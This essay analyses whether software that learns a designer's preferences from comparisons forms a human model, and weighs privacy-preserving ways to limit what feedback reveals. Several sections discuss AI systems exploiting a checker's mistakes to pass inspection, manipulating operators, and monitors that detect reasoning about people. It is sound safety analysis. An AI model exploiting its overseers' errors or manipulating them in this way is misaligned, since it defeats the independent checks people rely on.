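A program that has learned a designer's weights can predict which of two cars the designer will choose, so it contains a small human model. This matters if the reasons for wanting a powerful AI system without a human model also apply to a model made up of two numbers about a car.

### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urge AI safety researchers to put more effort into systems that work well without human models. At the time, almost all practical work on safe advanced AI assumed that the system would learn from people's choices, statements or approval. One of their examples of a human model is a program that accurately predicts whether people would approve of any outcome described to it. A design utility learned from comparisons is a small version of such a program, limited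 to outcomes that can be described with three numbers.

In their first argument, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers checking an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. The engineers first run it on made-up cities, and its plans look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. If the system knows about transport and nothing about people, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people approve of, the plan may look good partly because of that knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant say that the output of a system with a human model has more mutual information with the judgment of the people who check it, so their check is less independent.

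A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the real quality of 1,000 possible designs is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A human checker scores each design with a random error unrelated to its quality. One system picks the design with the highest real quality. Another has learned how the checker scores designs, errors included, and picks the one with the highest score.

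| Standard deviation of the checker's errors | Real quality, if picked for quality | Real quality, if picked for score | Checker's score, if picked for score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 7.2 |

As the checker becomes less reliable, the second system's design gets worse but scores higher. A checker comparing the two systems' designs would never score the first system's higher, because the second system picked the design with the highest score of all 1,000. These averages follow mathematically from the assumptions, but how large a real checker's errors are and how well a system could learn them are matters of judgment.

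Mutual information by itself is a blunt measure of this problem. Good designs pass a competent check and bad ones fail, so any useful check shares information with the designs. The harmful part is information about the checker's mistakes:

I(design; verdict | real quality)

This figure is the information that a design gives about the checker's verdict beyond what the design's real quality explains. It can stay low even if the system has a lot of information about which cars are good, as long as the system has none about where the checker makes mistakes.

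Leaving out the human model doesn't completely solve the problem. If engineers reject flawed designs and adjust the system until its designs pass, they gradually select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than in a system that predicts approval, which can aim for approval in every search, because it acts only when people revise the system.

### When the builders make a mistake

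Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that bugs do less harm in a system whose knowledge shares little information with human preferences. Their toy example is a system whose objective is correct except for its sign, so it pursues the opposite of what its builders intended. Such a system is probably useless if the objective is about solving puzzles, but if the objective is a detailed account of what people value, the system will aim for what they most want to avoid.

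A car program with this bug would be more like the puzzle solver. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the sign reversed, it would recommend Thick out of the five named cars, and anyone who read that car's mass would notice the problem. The mistake would be more serious if the program also controlled a factory, but learning the weights would not give it that control.

Knowledge of people could also help a faulty system hide what it is doing, get around security measures or manipulate its operators. As Kumar and Garrabrant put it, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They also worry that if a system cares about satisfying people's values, outsiders could extract concessions by threatening to harm the things those people value.

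Their last two concerns are that a detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and that predicting goal-directed people might produce goal-directed parts inside the system. They consider the second effect small. Neither is a serious worry for a formula with two free parameters. Only the arguments about checking and manipulation could apply to a design utility.

### What the proposal gives up

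Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even tasks that seem unrelated to people reveal something about the people who set them. Public transport is for human passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains information about its designer. In the car problem, one objective is how far a panel moves toward someone's feet, which implies that cars have occupants with feet that a crash can injure. A program given only three unnamed formulas would miss most of this, but it could still infer that somebody wants all three results to be low.

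They also admit that it is hard to get useful work from a system that has no information about what people want. Critics of the proposal make this point in terms of bits of information. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit about what people want halves the number that remain. The most useful systems will therefore be those that receive and correctly interpret the most bits, but to do that a system must model people well. On this view, avoiding human models necessarily limits performance.

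The argument is sound, but how much information about people a design utility contains depends on the task. If each of the car's five thicknesses can be set in steps of 0.1 mm, there are about 4 million possible cars, and specifying one takes 22 bits. About 12 bits are enough to describe a linear designer's weights to within 0.01 once the crash formulas and the list of objectives are known, and many different weights lead to the same car. So at least 10 of the 22 bits come from the formulas and the list of objectives. For an advertising campaign, nearly all the useful information would be about people.

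A version of the proposal called *STEM AI* accepts these limits. Its developers would train a system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to make sure it isn't processing anything else. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a system can do valuable scientific work without modeling people. It is much less certain that the approach would extend to science in general. Developers train today's leading general-purpose AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, and this training gives those systems the knowledge that STEM AI would leave out.

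STEM AI also couldn't help researchers align other AI systems with human goals, because its own safety depends on not thinking about people. It might even make things worse if its technology makes dangerous AI easier to build. A developer that leaves out human models may also lose to competitors that include them, unless it has a large lead or governments coordinate.

### What people can still oversee

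The strongest objection to the proposal is that it could undermine safety. Many plans for safe AI have people examine both a system's answers and how it reaches them. A crash test gives feedback on a result, while an engineer who marks each step of the system's reasoning as acceptable or not gives feedback on the process, and those marks reveal a good deal about how the engineer thinks. A system that must not learn about people has to do without most of this process feedback, so it may develop ways of reasoning that nobody understands.

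Supporters of the proposal reply that it could make monitoring easier. If a system models people, a monitor has to distinguish thoughts that help it understand a request from thoughts that help it manipulate the person who made it, and these may look very similar. If the system is not supposed to think about people at all, the monitor only has to detect whether it is doing so. It seems easier to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people than to distinguish honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

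Both sides are judging tools that don't yet work well enough to settle the matter. Both agree that avoiding human models and improving oversight address different risks, so success with either would be useful. The critics also concede that a system's ignorance of people could offer protection if the system is only somewhat more capable than humans. They doubt this would hold for a far more capable system, which might seek resources and could quickly learn about the people who control them.

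Choice feedback weakens the supporters' reply in a way that counting bits doesn't capture. Once the car program predicts the designer's next answer, the monitor has to allow that prediction while still excluding other reasoning about people. This is manageable if the prediction comes from a formula with two visible weights, but harder if it comes from somewhere inside a large neural network.

### Two numbers say little about a person

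A design utility probably reveals almost nothing about someone's wider goals. A weight of 0.6 on mass could come from an engineer who loves fast cars, a company that has to meet a fuel-economy rule, or a manager who has promised a lighter model by the spring. All three would give the same answers even though they want different things. The answers also reveal nothing about objectives that never varied between the cars on offer, such as pedestrian safety.

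The program can infer other facts about the designer from the weights only if its prior links those facts to the weights. If the prior treats the weights as statistically independent of the designer's age, politics or attitude to risk, learning the weights, however precisely, can't change the probabilities the program assigns to those traits.

There is also a mathematical limit on how much a few answers could help a system to deceive someone. Suppose a system could get a bad car past the designer with a misleading summary of the crash results. Different summaries would fool different designers, and the most effective one would fool a fraction p of them. After T yes-or-no answers, the system has one of at most 2ᵀ different records, and it can prepare a summary for each. None of those summaries would fool more than a fraction p of designers, so

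chance of fooling the designer ≤ 2ᵀ × p

This assumes that the system has no other information about the particular designer. If the best summary would fool one designer in a million, 12 answers raise that chance to at most 0.4%. After 20 answers, the formula's upper limit reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. If the best summary would fool one designer in a thousand, the limit reaches 100% after ten answers.

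The limit is generous because it assumes that the system can find the most effective summary for every record. A program that models only crash physics could not write such a summary. A system with a general understanding of people might have one that fools one designer in five before it asks any questions. In that case the limit gives no protection, and the designer's answers account for only a small part of the danger.

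### The model of how people answer

A program that chooses its own questions has to predict how likely the designer is to give each answer in order to work out which question would be most useful. This requires a formula for human error, such as the probit model, as well as a list of weights. Some knowledge of human behavior is therefore built into the program before the designer answers any questions.

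Suppose a program could offer the designer any pair of cars and used only the probit model to find the pair that would do the most harm. The designer will often pick the worse of two nearly equal cars but lose very little, and will almost never pick the worse car when the two are far apart, so the most harmful pair is somewhere in between. With a λ of 0.1, that pair differs in utility by about 0.106. The designer picks the worse car 23% of the time, for an average loss of 0.024, which is about the difference in utility between Middle and Light for a designer with equal weights.

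So a program that knows only this formula can't do much damage with one comparison. The calculation assumes that the designer's errors are random and that the program can influence the designer only through its choice of cars. A program that could also write explanations, reorder the options or leave out a crash result could influence the designer's choice in many other ways.

A program like this could raise concern because it already treats the designer as someone who reacts to what it does. Some people who favor avoiding human models would also exclude reasoning about agents in general, because a system that can reason about agents might find ways to act against its operators without knowing that they are human. People could reasonably disagree about whether a formula for predicting the designer's answers is a step toward such reasoning. Current design software uses the formula only to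 choose informative questions and does not search for ways to change the designer's mind.

### Rewarding what looks good

A program can exploit a person's mistakes without intending to deceive. *What failure looks like* gives the example of someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice. That person could try many ways of persuading Bob and see which work, or build a good model of Bob's behavior and search for actions that would lead him to vote for Alice. Neither method requires considering whether Alice would be good for Bob.

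Design software uses the second method when it models the designer's choices and searches for the car that the designer would pick. If the designer underestimates differences in intrusion and so wrongly prefers Soft to Rigid, as in the earlier example, the program will recommend Soft. The designer will approve the recommendation because the error that led to it will also affect the final check.

This is Kumar and Garrabrant's problem with independent checks, and a human model with only two free parameters is enough to produce it. Asking more questions would make the problem worse in one respect, because each answer brings the program's estimate closer to the designer's choices, errors included, and so leaves the designer fewer occasions to object. No theorem implies that the harm is large. In this case, one car is chosen over another, and the true intrusion figure is on the screen throughout.

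The weakness is also specific to one checker. A crash test doesn't share the designer's difficulty in picturing a toe board, and neither does a second engineer who has used injured drivers' cars as evidence for years. The program can't learn from its two numbers how to get past either of them. A model of the mistakes people make in general would weaken the second engineer's check too, but not the crash test.

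### Answers that add up

The argument that a design utility is tiny also depends on there being only one. If 200 engineers at a company each answer 12 comparisons on ten projects a year, the software collects 24,000 answers. Each answer still provides at most one bit, but with so many answers that limit matters little. The network at Novartis learned a useful part of chemists' shared taste from about 5,000 answers.

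The variety of designs may matter more than the total number. Suppose the same engineers use the software to design car bodies, child seats and hospital beds. The program could find that people who accept more intrusion to save mass in a car also accept thinner padding to save money in a child seat. It would then have learned that two sets of weights are related, although its prior treated them as unrelated. The independence result would no longer apply, because it depended on that prior, which the data have replaced. With enough products, the program might learn something like a measure of each engineer's attitude to other people's safety.

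Whether that would happen is a matter of judgment. Tests on language models have found only weak evidence that a few answers from one person reveal much beyond what is common to everyone. But the common part is what a system would need to predict or influence someone it has never dealt with, so it is only mildly reassuring that the personal part is small.

### The same 12 answers in two systems

Two hypothetical systems each receive 12 error-free answers from the designer with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. One is an optimizer trained only on a crash simulator. It receives three unnamed scores for each car, and its programmers have specified that utility is linear and that the answers are honest. The other is a language model trained on human writing, which is also given the meaning of each score.

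With the halving questions from earlier, 12 answers narrow the first weight to between 0.59 and 0.61 and each of the other two to between 0.19 and 0.21. Both systems can therefore work out that the designer would accept about half a kilogram of extra mass to reduce intrusion by a centimeter. For the optimizer, this is an exchange rate between the first score and the third. The optimizer can use this rate to rank cars the designer has never seen, but it cannot connect the rate to anything else.

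The optimizer couldn't have found the weights without its programmers' assumption that the designer's answers are honest. That assumption is a small model of human behavior, and people have to supply it. On AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI risk, the researcher Rohin Shah described a system that had to learn both what people want and how they plan, with no assumptions about either. It reproduced people's behavior, but the goals it learned were basically arbitrary. When Shah's team had a system pursue those goals, it scored about zero on average, as it would have with goals chosen at random.

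The language model has many more such assumptions. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI with a good grasp of human concepts might get the assumptions it needs by being told to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true, but the paper leaves open whether this would work. A language model has probably read much of that research already.

Take the earlier customer who is either a racing team or a maker of family cars, and suppose that the language model starts with a 10% probability of a racing team. If weights like these are 20 times as likely to come from a racing team, the probability of a racing team rises to

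(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 69%

The shift is only about 1.4 bits, but it lets the model use whatever else it has learned about racing teams, such as which arguments tend to persuade them. The optimizer, given the same two hypotheses, could stay at 10% because nothing in its prior connects racing teams with any particular weights.

The arithmetic is certain once the probabilities are given, but whether a real language model would use 12 comparisons this well is a matter of judgment. The model may draw the wrong conclusion, for instance if the customer is a family-car maker facing a new fuel-economy rule. Language models that tried to predict the Novartis chemists' choices often did no better than chance, although current models are far more capable. A wrong conclusion about a customer could do harm if the system acted on it confidently.

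If nobody gave the two systems the answers, the optimizer would have no information about this designer and could not choose between Light and Middle. The language model would lose an estimate of three weights but keep what it had learned about people from their writing.

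## Ways to limit what feedback reveals and what each costs

An optimizer with no information about the designer can't choose between Light and Middle, but it can return the whole Pareto front and let the designer choose in private. Otherwise, someone has to give the system limited information about the designer. The table compares five arrangements for the car, assuming a linear utility.

| Arrangement | Most the system can learn about the weights (bits) | Price |
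|---|---|---|
| The designer picks in private from the whole front | 0 | About 100 designs at a spacing of 0.1, or 10,000 at 0.01 |
| The designer states the weights to within 0.01 | About 12 | The designer has to know the weights |
| A separate program questions the designer and passes on scores | Whatever that program has learned | A second program to build and check |
| The designer answers 12 fixed questions, erased after each project | 6.3 | A coarser estimate, and new answers for each project |
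| The designer's device randomly flips 27% of 12 answers | 1.9 | About five times as many answers for the same precision |

Experiments have measured the price only for randomized answers, mostly with data pooled from many people. The other prices are calculations.

### Picking in private

A front with m objectives normally has m − 1 dimensions, so covering it takes on the order of (1/δ)^(m−1) designs if neighboring designs are to be about δ apart on each score.

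| Spacing δ | 3 objectives | 9 objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 390,625 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10 quadrillion |

For the car, a computer can do this within seconds by working through the three formulas for all 4 million cars in steps of 0.1 mm. But if each design took an hour-long crash simulation, 100 designs would take about four days on one machine, and 100 million would take more than 11,000 years. These estimates may be too low, because each point on the front requires several evaluations, as *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) points out.

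The shape of the front also matters. If nine nonnegative scores always sum to one, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has only 43,758 points, while one with a spacing of 0.01 has 352 billion.

Removing the designs that are worse on every objective doesn't narrow the choice much when there are many objectives. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) measured the share of designs that were Pareto-efficient in randomly generated problems. It was under 5% with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. Computing the exact Pareto front is infeasible for many combinatorial problems, according to *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), so programs approximate it. If the approximation misses the region the designer likes best, a system that gets no feedback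 has no signal to fill the gap.

Nobody can look through 10,000 cars by hand, but the designer could run a small program on their own computer that asks the 14 questions and ranks the front, so picking privately needn't take much effort. The pick reveals nothing to the system unless the system gets data on which car the company built. In that case, a pick from 100 equally likely designs reveals 6.6 bits.

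If the front is too large to send, the designer could use *private information retrieval* to fetch one design from it without revealing which. *PIR with Client-Side Preprocessing* (Ishai, Shi and Wichs, 2024) explains that in the classical form, the server has to do work proportional to the size of the database for every request. With a single server, sending much less than the whole database also requires public-key cryptography, so the choice stays secret only if the system can't break the encryption. Newer methods ease these limits by having the user download a small hint in advance. The system still has to compute the front first.

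### Searching without revealing the target

A designer who knows their own weights could explore the front step by step instead of requesting all of it. *Private Sequential Learning* (Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu, 2018) describes a person who submits a test setting to a database and receives the slope of every objective at that point. The person combines the slopes with their weights to work out whether the best setting is higher or lower. The database receives every test setting but never the weights.

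Suppose the setting lies between 0 and 1 and the person wants to find the best value to within 0.001. Halving takes ten requests, but the last one gives the answer away because it is right next to it. Asking about every multiple of 0.001 reveals nothing but takes 999 requests. A compromise is to divide the range into ten parts, search the right part by halving, and repeat the pattern of requests in the other nine. This takes 79 requests and leaves the database with ten equally plausible answers.

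Tsitsiklis and colleagues also have a method that needs only 27 requests. The person first checks ten narrow intervals, each 0.001 wide, and then searches one larger part of the range by repeatedly halving it. If one of the narrow intervals contained the answer, the search is a decoy. An observer who sees the requests to the database can never be certain that the search was real, but if every setting is equally likely to be best, it is real 99% of the time. Tsitsiklis and colleagues acknowledge that a practical observer might ignore the narrow intervals.

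For this case of equally likely settings, Xu, Xu and Yang (2019), in *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping*, prove nearly matching upper and lower limits on the number of requests. They find that hiding matters most late in the search, when the person already has a fairly accurate estimate, so an efficient searcher can hide very little at first and save the decoys for the end.

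### Stating weights or passing on scores

Stating the weights lets the system run a single optimization, but reveals about as much as a full series of questions. The designer can reveal less by rounding the weights. Three weights that sum to one and are multiples of 0.1 have only 66 possible combinations, so stating them reveals at most about 6 bits. Stating weights also doesn't reveal the designer's response times or reactions to particular cars.

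Putting a separate program between the designer and the optimizer seems safer, but scores can give the weights away. Suppose a small program has questioned our designer and learned the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. It tells the optimizer only that Rigid is worth 0.2 and Soft 0.554. Rigid scores 0, 0 and 1 on the three objectives, so its value is simply the third weight. Soft scores 0.59, 1 and 0, which gives

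0.59w₁ + w₂ = 0.554

The first two weights must sum to 0.8, so w₁ is 0.6 and w₂ is 0.2. Two scores are therefore enough to work out all the weights. If the program first rescales all its scores and shifts them by an unknown amount, four are enough.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used the same kind of calculation on commercial prediction services. They made an exact copy of one model on Amazon's service in 70 seconds, using 650 queries. When they had only category labels instead of numerical confidence values, they needed up to 100 times as many queries but could still match the target models on over 99% of inputs.

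Similarly, a questioning program that reports only which of two cars is better doesn't protect the weights for long. The optimizer can use the halving method on that program, which, unlike a designer, can compare millions of pairs without a mistake.

Separating the optimizer from the program that questions the designer still limits what the optimizer receives. It can't get more information about the designer than the program has collected, so if the program stops after four yes-or-no answers, the scores carry at most 4 bits. The scores also leave out response times, comments and the designer's identity, provided the program doesn't use them.

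### Asking fixed questions and erasing the answers

Fixing the questions in advance prevents the system from choosing them to study the designer, but it also makes the answers less informative. With two objectives, seven fixed questions divide the range of the first weight into eight parts, so the answers carry at most 3 bits, compared with 7 bits when each question depends on the earlier answers. Matching seven questions of that second kind would take 127 fixed ones.

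With three objectives, each question corresponds to a line across the triangle of possible weights. Twelve fixed questions divide the triangle into at most 79 regions, which gives the 6.3 bits in the table. Fixing the questions hides less as the number of objectives grows. With nine objectives, 12 fixed questions can separate up to 3,797 regions, or 11.9 bits, so fixing them hides almost nothing.

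Erasing the answers after each project prevents them from accumulating. The designer then has to answer 12 questions again for each new project, which would take about two minutes at the speed Lin and colleagues measured among engineers at Meta. Erasing everything derived from the answers is harder. Deleting the answers themselves achieves little if the system keeps the estimated weights, has already trained on the answers, or has a record of the cars it delivered.

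### Flipping answers at random

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of personal data can affect what an observer sees. In the *local* version, the designer's own device randomizes each answer before anyone else receives it. Xu, Sun and Cheng (2024), in *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings*, apply this to comparisons. A randomizing procedure A has privacy level ε if

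P(A(y) = z) ≤ e^ε × P(A(y′) = z)

for any two true answers y and y′ and any reported answer z. In other words, no report is more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under the other. A lower ε means more privacy. For yes-or-no answers, the device can meet this condition by flipping each answer with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

| Privacy level ε | Chance of a flip | Most one answer can carry (bits) | Answers needed, compared with no flipping |
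|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.002 | 401× |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.04 | 17× |
| 1 | 27% | 0.16 | 4.7× |
| 2 | 12% | 0.47 | 1.7× |
| 3 | 5% | 0.72 | 1.2× |

The last column follows from a theorem by Xu and colleagues. Flipping answers multiplies the error in the estimated utilities by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), and no method that works from the flipped answers can do much better. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so the number needed for the same accuracy is multiplied by the square of that factor.

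The program also has to correct for the flips. Suppose a designer whose errors follow the logistic law chooses Middle over Light two-thirds of the time, Light over Soft two-thirds of the time, and Middle over Soft four-fifths of the time. If the device flips a third of the answers, the reported shares are 56%, 56% and 60%. No utilities fit these shares under the logistic law, because the first two imply 61% for the third. The program can recover the original shares with the formula (x − p)/(1 − 2p), where x is the reported share and p is the chance of a flip.

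The extra answers soon become a burden for a single designer. At a privacy level of 1, an error-free designer would have to give at least about 72 answers, instead of 12, to determine the car's three weights to within 0.01. If the designer also gets one answer in ten wrong, the number rises to about 113.

Those answers would also weaken the protection. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a report at level ε can change the odds an observer assigns to the true answer by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1, an observer who starts out 50% confident in the true answer can become 73% confident. If the device answers the same question three times with fresh flips, the observer can become 95% confident. The device can prevent this by storing its first report and repeating it, but the information revealed by different questions about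 the same weights still accumulates.

*Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) distinguishes between protecting one comparison and protecting everything a person contributes. If 12 answers together must meet a privacy level of 1, and the device divides it equally among them, it has to flip 48% of them. Together, the 12 answers then carry at most 0.015 bits of information, too little to be useful for choosing a car.

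Randomizing a pick from a large front is no better. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) uses a rule that reports the true pick from K options with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1), and otherwise reports one of the others at random. With ε = 1, this rule would report the true pick 48% of the time with four cars, but only 2.7% of the time with 100.

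### What randomized answers cost in practice

Randomized answers work much better when many people supply them. Xu and colleagues tested their method on real choices by 60 people, who each compared all 45 pairs of ten cars. They randomly flipped some of the answers, at various privacy levels, and tried to recover the group's overall ranking. The average error was 0.076, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.084 for a version that didn't correct for the flips. The recovered group ranking was therefore nearly right, but it didn't show what any one buyer preferred.

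Jiang and colleagues measured the downside of limiting what feedback reveals when training language models. Their method randomizes the training step that each answer produces, rather than flipping the answers. The step usually goes slightly too far in the right direction and sometimes goes the opposite way, so the average is correct. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a dataset of about 161,000 comparisons between chatbot replies.

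| Method | Share of test pairs in which the model favored the preferred reply |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 64.8% |
| Randomized steps, ε = 1 | 63.6% |
| Flipped answers, ε = 1 | 60.3% |
| Randomized steps, ε = 0.5 | 59.4% |
| Flipped answers, ε = 0.5 | 58.6% |

The method loses little accuracy at a privacy level of 1, but the exact loss is uncertain because most results come from a single run and accuracy varies by about a percentage point between runs. The method uses each answer only once because a second pass through the data would double the privacy level.

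In this method, the training software handles the true answers and withholds them only from the trained model, so it acts somewhat like the separate questioning program. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the extra error in a linear utility shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers, if each person's device adds the noise, but in proportion to 1/n if a trusted program collects the true answers and adds noise once. With the trusted program, a hundred times as many answers reduce the extra error by a factor of 100 instead of 10. They tested this only on simulated data. Saha and Asi (2024), in *DP-Dueling*, prove a similar result for programs that choose their own questions. The performance lost to privacy becomes negligible over enough rounds, although their bound on that loss contains the sixth power of the number of dimensions.

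However, differential privacy does not give the safety proposal the protection it needs, because it hides how a particular person answered but still lets the system learn what people generally prefer. The language model trained by Jiang and colleagues is meant to learn those general preferences. Differential privacy would help a company worried about leaks of its engineers' opinions, but a system trained on many engineers' randomized answers would still end up with a human model.

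### Better designs require more information

If a system delivers a single car, that car can depend on the designer's weights only through what the system has received. Therefore

I(weights; delivered car) ≤ I(weights; everything the system receives)

If the system always delivers the designer's favorite of the four cars, it must disclose an average of at least 1.4 bits, the information in that pick. No arrangement of questions, noise or separate programs can reduce the disclosure below that unless the system sometimes delivers the wrong car.

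On a continuous front, less information means a coarser choice. After receiving T bits, a system can deliver at most 2ᵀ different designs. Here is the largest share of utility a designer could lose on the quarter-circle front from earlier, if those designs are placed as well as possible:

| Bits received | Designs the system can deliver | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 29% |
| 1 | 2 | 7.6% |
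| 2 | 4 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.5% |

The first few bits reduce the designer's loss the most. With 2 bits, the designer loses at most 1.9%, and the feedback may reveal only that the first weight is between 0.50 and 0.71. For a problem this simple, a limit far too low to identify the weights can therefore be acceptable. But with nine objectives and a similarly rounded front, cutting the loss to a quarter takes about eight more bits instead of one.

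The designer can also reveal fewer bits by asking the system for several designs and choosing among them in private. This takes more computation, because each bit the designer withholds doubles the number of designs needed. To keep the loss below 0.5% on the quarter circle, the system must produce one design if it has 3 bits, two if it has 2 bits, and eight if it has none.

Partial disclosure is useful when the full Pareto front would take too long to compute. Suppose a designer with nine objectives reveals only that mass gets at least half of the total weight. If all combinations of weights were equally likely beforehand, this reveals 8 bits of information. If the 100 million designs are spread evenly over the possible weights, the system needs to compute only about 390,000 of them. With hour-long simulations running on 1,000 machines, that cuts the computing time from 11 years to 16 days.
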